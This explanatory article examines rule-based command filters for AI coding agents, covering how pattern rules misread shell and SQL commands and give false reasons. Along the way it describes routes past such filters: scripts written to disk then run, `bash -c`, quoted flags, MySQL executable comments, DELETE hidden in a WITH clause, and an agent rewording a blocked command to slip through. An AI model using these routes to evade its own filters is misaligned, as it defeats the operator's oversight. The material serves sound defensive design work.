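# False positives and misstated reasons in rule-based command filters for AI agents

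## What a command filter does and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can operate, such as the command line. The model writes a command such as `npm test` or `DELETE FROM orders`, and a surrounding program passes it to a shell (the program that runs typed commands) or a database. Some commands destroy files or data, so makers of coding agents add a check before anything runs. A command filter is one such check. It reads the proposed shell command or SQL statement (SQL is the standard language for querying and changing databases) and allows it, blocks it, or asks a person to decide.

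Many command filters are rule-based, meaning they use written patterns rather than a trained model to decide whether to allow a command. Such a filter can make the wrong decision, by blocking a command it should have allowed or allowing one it should have blocked. It can also give a wrong explanation, one that describes an effect the command doesn't have. Either error can occur without the other, and those cases are the troubling ones. People tend to confuse the two errors because a wrong explanation usually accompanies a wrong decision.

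### One command from proposal to shell

In its documentation, Anthropic traces one command through a filter for its coding agent, Claude Code. The command, `rm -rf /tmp/build`, deletes the directory `/tmp/build` and its contents without asking for confirmation. The model, Claude, proposes it as a call to the tool for Bash, a common shell. Before making the call, Claude Code looks for hooks, which are scripts the user has registered to run at fixed points. It checks that the tool is Bash, then that some part of the command matches the pattern `rm *`, and only then starts the script and passes it the command. The script finds the characters `rm -rf` and prints the decision "deny". Claude Code then cancels the call before the command reaches the shell and shows Claude the reason.

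`npm test` fails the second check, so the script never starts. `rm file.txt` passes that check, so the script runs, but it exits without printing anything because the command doesn't contain `-rf`. This doesn't approve the command, which still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules.

Agents can also run SQL through shell commands. To build an agent that only reads from a database, Anthropic gives it the Bash tool and a hook that searches the whole shell command for seven words, including INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP, regardless of case. If the hook finds one, it blocks the command and the agent receives the message "Blocked: Only SELECT queries are allowed".

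Products use different names for allow, ask and block. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules. Anthropic says it checks the deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match. Google's *Policy engine*, the documentation for rules in the terminal agent Gemini CLI, lists `allow`, `deny` and `ask_user`, with a numeric priority to settle conflicts. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a rule set to `false` makes the editor ask for approval rather than block the command. A bad match takes one keypress to get past in an editor that asks, but it halts the job in a tool that blocks. When Gemini CLI runs without a person present to answer, it treats `ask_user` as `deny`.

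Who reads the explanation depends on the outcome. In Claude Code, a hook's reason for "ask" goes to the operator, the person who runs the agent and answers its permission prompts (requests to approve or reject one action). When a hook blocks a command with "deny", the reason goes to Claude, which uses it to decide what to try next. The reason for "allow" goes only to a debug log. Google returns the message for a denied command to both the model and the user.

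The third reader is whoever looks at the logs afterwards, and that person may have little information. For each permission decision, Anthropic lists a log event with the tool's name, the verdict (accept or reject) and the verdict's source, such as a configuration file, a hook or the user. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar event for its coding agent Codex, which records approval or denial and whether configuration or a user decided. An auditor can count blocks from these events, but also needs the command and the message to check whether the reasons were true.

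Some prompts don't explain why a command needs approval. Anthropic's sample prompt for `npm test` shows the command, the description "Run the test suite", and the line "This command requires approval". That last line can hardly be false of any command that triggers it, because it doesn't describe what the command does. A more specific message would help an operator decide, but it could also misdescribe the command.

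### Three kinds of rule

The simplest rules match a word or a regular expression anywhere in the raw text of the command. A regular expression is a compact notation for text patterns, in which `\s+` stands for one or more spaces and `.*` for any run of characters. The SQL hook above works this way, as does a sample rule from Microsoft, `/dangerous/`, which makes the editor prompt the user about any command that contains "dangerous", including one that opens a file called `dangerous-goods.csv`.

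A prefix rule checks how a command begins. Google gives the example of a rule with the prefix `git` that asks before every use of git, the program developers use to track and share changes to code. Words later in the line don't trigger a prefix rule, but the rule can miss a command that is written another way. Anthropic points out that a Claude Code rule against commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, though the two do the same thing.

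Other filters first parse the command, working out its structure roughly as the shell would. One line can hold several commands, joined by operators such as `&&` ("then, if that succeeded") or `;`. Claude Code splits the line at these operators, strips off wrappers such as `timeout 30`, and compares each piece with the rules. A rule that requires approval for `git clean` therefore still applies to `cd /tmp && git clean -f`. It also applies to `echo "$(git clean -f)"`, because the shell runs whatever is inside `$( )`. GitHub's draft *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a parser for the same purpose, which splits a line into segments and extracts the command name from each.

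Real products mix the three. Claude Code applies prefix patterns to parsed pieces. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, the code editor runs its built-in rules against deleting critical directories on both the raw text and each parsed piece. Parsing also has limits. Microsoft warns that its editor parses commands for the zsh and fish shells with a grammar made for Bash. When Claude Code can't parse a line, it asks the user.

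### Counting wrong decisions

A false positive is a harmless or authorised command that the filter stops or flags. If the filter stops it, it is also called a false block. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful or unauthorised command that the filter lets through. A sample hook from Anthropic can produce both. It blocks any command whose text starts with `rm` and returns the message "Blocked: rm commands are not allowed". By the logic of the script, it would block `rmdir old`, which removes a directory only if it is empty, but would not block `cd /tmp && rm -rf build`.

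Two rates summarise a filter's false positives, and they answer different questions:

- false-positive rate = harmless commands flagged ÷ all harmless commands
- precision = harmful or unauthorised commands flagged ÷ all commands flagged

In a hypothetical week, an agent proposes 1,000 harmless commands and 10 harmful ones, and the filter flags 20 of the harmless commands and 5 of the harmful ones. The false-positive rate is only 2 per cent (20/1,000), but the precision is 20 per cent (5/25), so four of every five alerts are mistaken. The filter also misses 5 harmful commands, which neither rate measures.

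These definitions depend on what counts as "harmless" and "authorised", which can differ between operators. The directory in Anthropic's worked example, `/tmp/build`, has the name of a disposable build folder. An operator who had just asked for a clean build would call that block a false positive, but one who kept the only copy of something there would not, even though the text of the command is the same. Any count of false positives therefore rests on somebody's judgement of what the operator wanted, and a filter that checks only the text has no access to that.

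### Misreading and overbroad policy

False positives come from two sources that need different repairs. The first is a pattern that matches commands its policy wasn't meant to cover. For example, Zed advises users to write the pattern for `rm` with a word-boundary marker on each side, as `\brm\b`, so that it doesn't match "storm". Without the markers, the pattern also matches `terraform plan` and `npm run format`, which have nothing to do with deletion. A better pattern or a parser would fix this.

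In other cases the filter parses the command correctly but applies a policy that covers too much. The deny rule `Bash(aws *)`, one of Anthropic's examples, blocks every use of the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud service, including `aws s3 ls`, which only lists what is in storage. Adding a rule that allows `aws s3 ls` makes no difference, because deny rules override allow rules. A better parser would not help either. Someone has to narrow the policy or decide that its breadth is worth the nuisance. An administrator who wants to keep the agent out of the cloud account entirely would not call this a false positive.

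A rough way to distinguish the two errors is to tell whoever wrote the rule exactly what the command does and ask whether the rule was meant to cover it. If they say no, the filter misread the command. If they say yes but acknowledge that this command is harmless, the policy is too broad.

### Two claims inside a stated reason

A stated reason is the explanation that a filter shows or logs for its decision. It usually combines a claim about what the command does with a claim that this is dangerous or against policy. For example, "Blocked: rm commands are not allowed" contains the claims that the command is an `rm` command and that `rm` commands are forbidden. Either claim may be implicit. "Only SELECT queries are allowed" states the policy and implies that the command was not a SELECT query. The sample message in Google's documentation, "Deletion is permanent", describes an effect and only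 implies that the command is dangerous or forbidden.

Either claim can be false on its own. For `rmdir old`, the description is false. For `aws s3 ls`, both parts of the message "AWS command, forbidden" would be true, but only the first part of "AWS command, dangerous" would be true.

A misstated reason is a false description of the command, whether or not the filter's decision was right. If the message describes the command accurately but wrongly calls it dangerous, the error is an ordinary false positive. The false-positive rate and precision don't measure whether descriptions are true, so a filter could have perfect precision and still misdescribe every command it stopped.

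### Four commands and one rule

Suppose a filter blocks any command whose text matches `git\s+push\s+.*--force` and reports "force push". An ordinary `git push` uploads new work to a shared server, while a force push overwrites what is already there and can discard other people's work. The rule and the commands in this table are constructed examples.

| | The description "force push" is true | The description "force push" is false |
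|---|---|---|
| Stopping the command is right | `git push --force origin main` | `echo 'git push --force is forbidden' && rm -rf ~/project` |
| Stopping the command is wrong | `git push --force origin my-scratch`, at the user's request | `git push origin main && npm install --force` |

If the whole team works from `main` and nobody authorised overwriting it, then `git push --force origin main` is the case the rule's author had in mind, and the filter blocks it for the right reason.

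The filter correctly identified the push to `my-scratch` as a force push. But the policy is too broad, because the branch belongs to the user, nobody else works on it, and the user asked for the force push.

In `git push origin main && npm install --force`, the push is ordinary. The `--force` belongs to the second command, where it tells the package manager npm to download packages again even if it has copies on disk. The pattern matches because `.*` matches any text between the two commands, including the `&&`. If the user wanted both steps, this single false match makes the filter block a harmless line and describe it incorrectly.

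The remaining command prints a sentence about force pushes and then deletes the user's project directory. Nobody asked for the deletion, so the filter is right to block the line, but it does so by luck. The line contains no force push, only the words for one inside quotation marks, and the rule contains nothing about `rm`. Without the `echo`, the rule would let the deletion through. A filter that parsed the line would find an `echo` and an `rm`, and a force-push rule would match neither. That filter would protect the directory only if it also had a rule about `rm`, and its message could then give the real reason for the block.

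Suppose the filter asks the operator for approval instead of blocking the command outright. The prompt gives "force push" as the reason. The operator sees that `git push --force` is only quoted text in the command, concludes that the filter has made another mistake, and approves. An operator can override the filter this way, by letting a flagged command run, or by changing the settings so that the filter no longer checks such commands. For instance, saving an allow rule lets every matching command run without a prompt. Either way, the operator overrides a correct stop because the stated reason was false.

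The operator has some reason to make this inference. If 49 of every 50 prompts with a false description concern harmless commands (an invented figure), approving whenever the reason is wrong would be correct 49 times in 50, but the remaining approval would delete the project. An agent that reads the message could also cause the deletion. Told that the problem is a force push, it might drop the sentence that mentions one and propose `rm -rf ~/project` alone, which this rule doesn't match. The log would show a force push that never took place and no attempted deletion.

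The main worry about misstated reasons is that an operator who notices that the stated reason is false may override a correct block. This is still only a hypothesis to test against the evidence. It requires that operators compare the message with the command, treat a false message as grounds for approval, and stop reading before they reach the `rm`. The message won't change the outcome for operators who read the whole line, because they will catch the deletion anyway. Nor will it change the outcome for operators who approve nearly everything without looking, and for them the number of prompts matters much more than the wording of the reason.

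## Why text patterns misread shell commands and SQL

The force-push rule matched `git push origin main && npm install --force` because the line contains both of the rule's words, even though `--force` belongs to `npm install`. The rule treated the line as a single string, but before running anything, a shell divides the line into commands, works out which quoted pieces belong together and replaces variables with their values. A database processes an SQL statement in a similar way. A filter that skips these steps can match words that have no effect. It also lacks information from outside the text, such as what a directory contains, that can determine whether a command is harmful.

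### Words the shell never runs

Emanuel and Gordon's *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)*, an open-source hook for coding agents, contains the pattern `git\s+reset\s+--hard`. A hard reset discards changes that the user hasn't yet committed (saved to the project's history), so there is good reason to have a rule about it. But on raw text the pattern also matches `grep "git reset --hard" docs.md`, which searches a file for the phrase, and `git commit -m 'Ban git reset --hard'`, which puts the phrase in the message attached to a commit. It matches this command as well:

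```
cat <<EOF > guide.md
Never run git reset --hard here.
EOF
```

This is a heredoc, a block of text inside a command that the shell passes to a program as input. Here the program is `cat`, and the result is a file containing a warning. None of these commands discards any work. An agent that writes documentation about dangerous commands, or works on the code of a command filter, would trigger the rule repeatedly.

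Ignoring everything in quotes would remove two of these false positives, but it would also create misses. In `bash -c "git reset --hard"` the quoted text is a program, and Bash runs it. Even a commit message can do damage:

```
git commit -m "Explain `git reset --hard`"
```

Programmers use backticks to mark code in ordinary prose, so an agent could easily write this commit message. But Bash runs a backticked command inside double quotes and inserts its output, so it would do the hard reset and discard the changes before starting the commit. Single quotes around the message would make the command harmless. Quoting also matters in heredocs, where Bash runs backticked commands in the body after `<<EOF` but not after `<<'EOF'`. The effect also depends on the receiving program, since `cat <<EOF` prints the body and `bash <<EOF` executes it.

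### Matches that cross from one command to the next

A simple rule against recursive deletion (removing a directory and everything in it), `rm\s.*-r`, fails in the same way as the force-push rule. It matches `rm notes.txt && cp -r src backup`, which deletes one file and copies a directory, even though the `-r` belongs to `cp`.

The rule's author can replace `.*` with `[^;&|]*`, which stops at the first semicolon, ampersand or vertical bar. This works unless one of those characters appears inside quotes. Suppose a team uses the pattern `git\s+commit[^;&|]*--no-verify` to block commits that skip the project's automatic checks. The filter allows `git commit -m "Fix parser; add test" --no-verify` because the pattern can't match past the semicolon in the message.

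Patterns that rely on word boundaries can also match harmless commands. The position between a hyphen and a letter counts as a word boundary, so Zed's pattern `\brm\b` matches `docker run --rm alpine ls`. This command starts a temporary container (an isolated environment for running software), lists the files in it and then discards the container, so none of the user's files are at risk.

### Danger that depends on the target

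Some rules match exactly the command they describe, whether or not it is dangerous. By default, dcg blocks `rm -rf` unless the path is in a temporary directory. In Emanuel and Gordon's example, a user asks an agent to "delete the build artifacts" and the agent runs `rm -rf ./build`. That path isn't in a temporary directory, so the rule as they describe it covers a deletion the user requested. The documentation also shows how to add this command to the list of exceptions, with the reason "Build cleanup".

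A text rule that uses location as a stand-in for whether anyone needs the files can also permit harmful deletions. For example, a rule that permits any deletion under `/tmp/` would permit `rm -rf /tmp/../home/ana`, which deletes a user's home directory because `..` steps up a level. If `/tmp/work` is a symbolic link (a pointer to another directory), `rm -rf /tmp/work/*` empties the directory it points to. Variables can cause even more damage, because the same text can have very different effects. `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` clears a build folder when `BUILD_DIR` has a value, but when the variable is empty, the shell turns the command into `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the machine.

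### SQL keywords that write nothing

Many database tools for agents offer a read-only mode, and some enforce it with a list of write keywords, as Anthropic's SQL hook does. The read-only guard in ractogateway, a Python package, uses a case-insensitive pattern that matches such keywords, including REPLACE, as whole words.

A pattern that looks for `DELETE` in a raw SQL statement matches `SELECT * FROM audit_log WHERE action = 'DELETE'`. This query looks up past deletions in a log and deletes nothing. `'DELETE'` is a string literal that the database compares with the values in the `action` column.

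Some developers accept this error knowingly. The *Unit tests for database security functions* in the package toolfront require its check to refuse `SELECT * FROM products WHERE description LIKE '%UPDATE%'`, as well as a SELECT followed by a comment that mentions DELETE. A note in the code calls the approach "conservative". This case is hard to classify as either a misreading or an overbroad policy, because the developers never wanted to ban searches for the word "UPDATE" but knew that their check would do so and wrote the result into the tests.

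Column names can cause false positives when a pattern has no word boundaries. A bare, case-insensitive `UPDATE` matches `SELECT updated_at FROM orders`, which only reads data. `\bUPDATE\b` fixes this because the "d" in `updated_at` means there is no word boundary after "update". The toolfront tests include a similar case, in which a query on a table called `deleted_items` should pass. A column named `"last-update"` would still trigger the rule, because there is a word boundary between the hyphen and "update".

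Matching whole words doesn't help when a word has two meanings. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes a server that connects agents to MySQL databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. The GitHub user shahar-shabtay-ni reported in *REPLACE() string function blocked as mutating operation in SELECT queries* that the server's read-only mode refused queries such as `SELECT REPLACE(product_name, 'Old', 'New') FROM products`. Here `REPLACE()` swaps text in the query's output without changing the table, whereas `REPLACE INTO` writes rows and overwrites old ones. The server refused both because REPLACE was on its list of forbidden words.

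The bug report proposes matching only `REPLACE INTO`, but this would miss `REPLACE users VALUES (1, 'John')` because INTO is optional in MySQL. A safer fix, which the report also mentions, is to exempt REPLACE when an opening bracket follows it. The developer calghar (2026) made a similar change to a multi-database guard whose rule against MySQL's file-reading function `load_file` had also rejected columns of that name.

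AWS's server for the PostgreSQL database has a second list, aimed at SQL injection (inserting SQL into a query through untrusted input). The blogger kakakakakku (2026) found that the server refuses `SELECT pg_sleep(10)`, which waits ten seconds, and queries containing `OR '1'='1'`, which adds a condition that is always true. Attackers use both, but neither changes data. Whether refusing them is a mistake depends on the operator, who may not want an agent to tie up a connection or pull every row of a large table.

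`SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` is harder still to label. It contains the word UPDATE, so a keyword rule stops it. It reads rows and locks them so no other transaction can change them until the current one ends. Bytebase, a database management tool, doesn't count it as a write. But MySQL's query router documentation lists it among the statements that need a server that accepts writes, and PostgreSQL requires permission to update a table before it will lock rows this way. Stopping the statement is a false positive if the read-only mode is meant only to protect data from change, but not if the mode is also meant to keep agents from holding up other users.

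### A WHERE on the next line

In SQL, `DELETE FROM orders` empties the whole table, and a WHERE clause limits the deletion to certain rows. A rule against DELETE without WHERE is therefore sensible, and dcg has one for SQLite. A simple pattern for such a rule is `DELETE\s+FROM\s+\w+(?!.*WHERE)`, where `(?!...)` means "unless this follows". This pattern and the two statements below are constructed examples.

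```
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE id = 5
```

This statement deletes only one order, because the database treats the line break before WHERE as a space. The rule fires anyway because the dot in most regular-expression engines matches any character except a line break, so the search for WHERE stops at the end of the first line.

Most engines have an option that lets the dot match line breaks. Turning it on repairs this case and breaks another:

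```
DELETE FROM orders;
SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = 5;
```

The first statement empties the table, but the pattern no longer flags it because the search now continues into the second statement, which contains a WHERE. Before the repair, the pattern would have caught this deletion.

A filter that produces false positives can also let harmful statements through. AWS's MySQL server, which refused `SELECT REPLACE(...)`, also let some writes through. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that SQL comments could get a statement past the read-only check. AWS doesn't explain how, but MySQL executes text inside comments that begin with `/*!`, so a filter that removes comments before looking for keywords can miss a write inside one. For AWS's PostgreSQL server, *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes an incomplete list of forbidden inputs that could let an attacker modify data.

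### What parsing repairs

A filter that parses the command avoids most of these errors. An SQL parser turns a statement into a tree in which `'DELETE'` is a value, `updated_at` is a column and `REPLACE(...)` is a function call. It also attaches each WHERE to its own DELETE, regardless of line breaks. A shell parser similarly distinguishes the characters that separate commands from the same characters inside quotes.

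In *SQLGuard MCP*, Advaith789 compared several approaches on 76 queries, 30 of them legitimate analysis and 46 attacks. A list of forbidden keywords blocked 5 of the legitimate queries and missed 12 of the attacks. SQLGuard, which parses the statement and checks every part of the parse tree, made no errors. Advaith789 acknowledges writing both the guard and the queries, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how SQLGuard would handle anyone else's queries. The test is more useful for showing why the simpler methods fail.

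One of those methods parsed each statement but checked only the top of the tree. It blocked no legitimate query, yet it missed as many attacks as the keyword list did. One example shows the reason:

```
WITH d AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *) SELECT * FROM d
```

This statement is a SELECT at the top level, but in PostgreSQL it deletes every row of `orders` and then displays the deleted rows. Bytebase counts such a statement as a write.

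Even with a correct parse tree, a filter needs rules for what the parts mean. In PostgreSQL, `EXPLAIN DELETE FROM orders` describes how the database would carry out the deletion, without deleting anything. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM orders` deletes the rows and reports how long it took. A rule that blocks the keyword `DELETE` stops both. A filter that uses a parser can distinguish them, but only if whoever wrote it knew the difference and added a rule for it.

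Parsers also have gaps. Apache Superset, a data analysis tool, uses a parser to check that queries are read-only. For some PostgreSQL statements, including CALL and COPY, the parser produced only a generic "command" node with no structure inside, and the check let them pass. The developer sha174n proposed a fix. SQLGuard uses the same parser but refuses any statement that the parser turns into that node. This prevents those misses but can cause false positives, since a refused CALL may have been harmless.

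Function calls can also hide writes. A parser classifies `SELECT refresh_totals()` as an ordinary SELECT, but whether it writes anything depends on the function's code, which is stored in the database and doesn't appear in the statement.

Workarounds that avoid parsing tend to fix one error and introduce another. The guard that calghar worked on deletes comments and quoted text before it looks for keywords, so it doesn't mistake the string `'DELETE'` for a command. But PostgreSQL uses double quotes for names. As calghar noted, `SELECT "pg_read_file"(...)` calls a function that reads files on the server, and the guard deletes the function's name before checking it.

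### How dcg separates commands from data

For the shell, dcg makes the most explicit attempt to separate text that runs from text that doesn't. According to Emanuel and Gordon, it sorts the pieces of a command into categories before applying its rules. It always checks command words and unquoted arguments, as well as code that follows a flag such as the `-c` in `bash -c`. It skips comments and can skip single-quoted strings. It gives less scrutiny to quoted arguments of commands it lists as safe. It treats any text it can't classify as text that will run.

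dcg also uses a quick pattern match to look for signs of a heredoc or inline script, such as `<<` or `python -c`. If it finds any, it extracts the enclosed text and parses it in the language the text is written in. If the text is a shell script, dcg runs each command in it through the whole process again. This lets dcg block `bash -c "git reset --hard"` and allow `grep "git reset --hard" docs.md`.

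Emanuel and Gordon, who made dcg, claim "a significant reduction in false positives" for this method but give no figure. The documentation is inconsistent about which error is worse. In one place it ranks missed dangerous commands as worse, but in another it states, "A blocked legitimate command is more disruptive than a missed dangerous one". By default, dcg follows the second view. If parsing fails or the check takes longer than 200 milliseconds, it generally lets the command run, in some cases after a quick search for a few critical patterns.

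Sorting text into code and data also works only for one command at a time. An agent can use a heredoc to write `git reset --hard` into `cleanup.sh`, where it is only data, and then run `bash cleanup.sh`, which contains no forbidden words. Emanuel and Gordon acknowledge that a model can get around the hook by writing scripts to disk. To catch this, a filter would have to read the script before it runs.

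### When harmless and harmful commands share the same text

Better parsing can't help if the harmless command and the harmful one are identical. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) builds a general argument on this point by dividing dangerous actions into lexical and semantic threats. In a lexical threat, a fixed piece of text reveals the danger, as in `rm -rf /`. A semantic threat looks routine but is dangerous because of its purpose, destination or content.

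His clearest semantic example is `kubectl get secret`, which retrieves stored credentials from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An engineer may type it to find out why a program won't start, and a thief may type exactly the same characters to steal the credentials.

A filter that reads only a command's text must give the same verdict on harmful and harmless uses of identical text. If a share *p* of a command's uses are harmful, allowing it is wrong in a share *p* of cases and blocking it is wrong in a share 1 − *p*. No rule based on the text alone can have an error rate on that command below the smaller of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 1,000 uses of `kubectl get secret` are thefts. The filter can allow all of them and miss 5 thefts, or block all of them and stop 995 harmless requests. It could also ask the operator, who may know the purpose,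 but 995 of the prompts would be unnecessary.

This argument is logically sound, and it applies equally to a language model that is given only the text of the command, but it is unclear how many commands it covers. Yang lists five pairs of harmless and harmful actions that he says share the same surface, but he describes only the `kubectl` pair as identical. In another pair, both actions use `curl` to send data, one to the team's monitoring service and the other to an attacker, so the commands contain different addresses. In a third, the harmless action is a `SELECT` limited to 100 rows, and the harmful one is a `COPY ... TO PROGRAM 'curl'` that sends a whole table out of the database. These two commands have few words in common, and a rule could catch the `COPY`, although Yang is right that an attacker could extract the table in other ways.

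### Yang's attempt to write better rules

Yang also tested the claim. He started with a filter of 170 rules, wrote an additional set for cloud services, Kubernetes and automated build systems, and measured both on 189 actions he had held back while writing the new rules. The table gives the percentage of actions that received exactly the right verdict (allow, warn, review or block).

| Category | Yang's label | Original rules | With added rules |
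|---|---|---|---|
| Shell persistence | lexical | 73 | 77 |
| Files and configuration | mixed | 50 | 58 |
| Cloud permissions and secrets | mixed | 40 | 70 |
| Outgoing network traffic | semantic | 52 | 65 |
| Build systems and infrastructure code | semantic | 36 | 48 |
| Software packages | semantic | 50 | 50 |
| Monitoring and difficult harmless cases | semantic | 59 | 59 |
| Data and databases | semantic | 29 | 29 |
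| All actions | | 48 | 56 |

Yang emphasises the three categories that showed no change and calls the result a "negative proof" that rules can't separate semantic threats from harmless actions. The experiment had one author and tested only one set of added rules, so it is weaker evidence for that claim than he suggests.

Two other categories that he labels semantic did improve, by 13 and 12 points. In the text he counts these among the categories with stable signatures, which contradicts the labels in his results. The added rules cover cloud services, Kubernetes and build systems. He reports none for databases, so the database score may be unchanged only because nobody tried to improve it.

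The false-positive rate also seems inconsistent with Yang's explanation. He argues that any rule that catches a semantic attack must also flag its harmless counterpart, so each new catch adds a false alarm. But he reports a false-positive rate of 22.4 per cent both before and after he added the rules, while the share of dangerous actions missed fell from 52.9 to 33.3 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a set of 58 harmless and 87 dangerous actions, with 13 false positives both times and misses falling from 46 to 29.

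The language model Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 78 to 86 per cent of actions in the three unchanged categories. If the model worked from the same record of each action as the rules did, most of the pairs in those categories can't have been identical, because no method can separate identical records. The records must then have contained information that Yang's patterns didn't capture. This is a weakness of patterns, since it may take a great many of them to cover every way of sending a table out of a database. But the argument from identical text doesn't prove that patterns can't cover them all.

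The sample is also small. The 189 actions are split into eight categories, with about 24 in each on average, so a single action can change a category's result by around four percentage points.

### Rules that use more than the text

A rule can be fixed in advance and still use facts from outside the command. For example, `git reset --hard` destroys any uncommitted changes, but the command's text doesn't show whether there are any. A filter could first run `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes, and block the reset only when the list isn't empty.

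Emanuel and Gordon's dcg already does something similar. It normally blocks `git checkout -- .`, which discards edits to files. But agents often get stuck partway through a rebase (replaying a series of commits on top of newer work), and discarding edits is then a common way out. Git keeps a directory named `.git/rebase-merge` or `.git/rebase-apply` during a rebase, and dcg allows the command if it finds either one. The check is approximate, because the files could contain edits that the user wants to keep even during a rebase.

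Paths are another source of information. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a filter that works out which files a command would touch. It expands abbreviations for the home directory, follows symbolic links up to a limit, and gives each path a score based on how sensitive the file is and whether the command reads or writes it. The score for the whole command is that of its riskiest path:

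path score = max over all paths *p* of γ(read or write, sensitivity of *p*)

Here γ is a table of risk scores between 0 and 1 that the filter's designers set. Reading `/etc/os-release`, which names the operating system, gets a low score, while appending to `/etc/profile`, which shells load at login, gets a high one. A rule that blocked everything under `/etc` would stop both commands. If a file contains secrets, reading it is enough for a high score. CARE also applies other checks and passes doubtful commands to a language model. Liu and colleagues report that the whole system flagged 0.91 per cent of harmless commands on their main test.

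A filter could use ownership to judge the force push to `my-scratch`. Git records who wrote each commit, so the filter could look up the commits that the push would overwrite and stop the push only if somebody else wrote one of them. A filter could also keep a list of the directories an agent has created during a session and let the agent delete those without asking. The value of these suggestions would depend on how often the records are complete. The checks also take time, and the files can change between the check and the command.

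None of this shows why someone wants a credential. CARE has no access to the user's request or the earlier conversation. To distinguish the two uses of `kubectl get secret`, a filter needs some record of what the current task permits, such as a list of the secrets the agent may read. With that list, a plain rule could handle many cases, but it wouldn't stop an agent from stealing a secret it has permission to read.

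With SQL, operators can often rely on the database's own permissions instead of a text filter, because the database parses every statement. If the agent's account can only read, `SELECT REPLACE(...)` runs and `REPLACE INTO` fails, without a keyword list. AWS describes the read-only mode of its MySQL server as "a best-effort safeguard" and calls the account's permissions the effective boundary. Permissions help less when the agent has to make some changes, since an account that can delete one row of `orders` can usually delete all of them.

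### What undecidability does and doesn't rule out

Computability theory sets a different limit. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

A line of shell shows how this affects filters:

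```
python3 search.py; rm -rf ~/project
```

Suppose `search.py` only does calculations and never touches a file. The line then deletes the project if and only if `search.py` finishes. A filter that could always tell whether such a line deletes anything could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. His proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, checking every possible state would settle the question in principle, but it would take far too long.

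So a filter that classifies every possible script must misclassify some. Its designer can choose which kind of error it makes, for example by having it refer any script it can't analyse to the operator, which produces false positives instead of misses. In practice a filter would treat this line as a deletion, because an operator wants to know what a command could do.

The theorem doesn't determine which scripts a filter will get wrong or how many of them agents write. It doesn't apply to `SELECT updated_at FROM orders` or `grep "git reset --hard" docs.md`, because neither contains an arbitrary program to analyse. A parser can show in a fraction of a second that the first reads a column and the second searches a file, so a filter that blocks either one has made an avoidable mistake.

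Text patterns cannot distinguish an authorized command from an unauthorized one with identical text, and this limit is also separate from Rice's theorem. The behaviour of `kubectl get secret` is well known, but even a perfect analysis of it would not establish whether the person who ran the command had permission.

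## How a filter comes to state the wrong reason

Most rule-based filters show a fixed message whenever a rule matches. The person who wrote the rule wrote that message with certain commands in mind, so if the rule matches some other command, the message describes something the agent never tried to do.

### A note blocked as `docker compose down`

Phantom, an open-source AI agent, checks each shell command against a list of regular expressions. The list includes `docker\s+compose\s+down`, `git\s+push\s+.*--force`, `git\s+reset\s+--hard` and a pattern for `rm -rf /`. Each pattern has a short label. When a pattern matches any part of a command, Phantom blocks the command and returns "Blocked dangerous command", followed by the label in quotation marks.

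In April 2026 a contributor reported that this had gone wrong twice. On 25 April, Phantom blocked a heredoc containing a journal entry that described an earlier blocked attempt and repeated the forbidden phrase. On 27 April, while drafting the bug report, the contributor tried to save a short JavaScript program that would reproduce the fault. The program also contained a forbidden phrase, so Phantom blocked the command with the message `Blocked dangerous command: "docker compose down"`. Running `docker compose down` stops and removes an application's containers, but the blocked command would only have written a file.

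The contributor then ran copies of four patterns on six commands:

| Test command | Result | Rule that matched |
|---|---|---|
| `git push --force origin main` | blocked | force push |
| A heredoc that writes "Reminder: git push --force is forbidden" to `note.md` | blocked | force push |
| `echo 'CONTRIBUTING says git push --force is forbidden'` | blocked | force push |
| `printf '%s\n' 'A session tried docker compose down' >> /tmp/j.md` | blocked | `docker compose down` |
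| `echo 'hello world'` | allowed | none |
| `ls -la` | allowed | none |

Of the blocked commands, only the real force push should have been blocked. The heredoc, the `echo` and the `printf` are false positives, and the filter's stated reasons for blocking them are also false, because none of them pushes anything or touches a container. The contributor picked these commands to show the fault, so the results don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

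Phantom's wording makes the error worse because the quotation marks enclose the rule's label but appear to quote the agent's command. An auditor who saw only this message would conclude that the agent had tried to take an application down. The `printf` line records an earlier blocked attempt, so blocking it produces a message about a second attempt that never happened. The contributor also worried that the agent would start to avoid the forbidden phrases with wording like "the operation that was blocked yesterday", making its journal less exact.

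truffle-dev, in *hooks*, proposed a small repair: delete the bodies of heredocs from the text before looking for matches. Without the change, 2 of 15 tests failed, both of them harmless heredocs that Phantom wrongly blocked. With it, all 15 passed. truffle-dev acknowledges that the `echo` and `printf` cases remain. GitHub lists the proposal as open, with no reply from a Phantom maintainer.

The proposed code has two other weaknesses that the tests don't cover. It recognises a heredoc only if a line break comes immediately after the opening marker, so Phantom would still block the common form `cat <<EOF > guide.md`. It also deletes the body regardless of which program receives it, so a force push inside `bash <<EOF` would get through.

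### A warning about flag names

The Phantom message named the wrong command. In a Claude Code case from February 2026, the message misdescribed the command's text. AndersHeie (2026), in *Add option to disable 'Command contains quoted characters in flag names' warning*, reported that this warning had begun to appear on ordinary commands such as `git commit -m "message"`. The flag, or option, in that command is `-m`, and only its value is in quotation marks.

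The warning probably exists because quotation marks can hide a flag from a filter. A shell removes them before it runs a command, so `git push --"force"` is a force push, but a rule that searches for `--force` won't find it. AndersHeie didn't identify the pattern that triggers the warning, and asked Anthropic to document it so that users could rephrase their commands.

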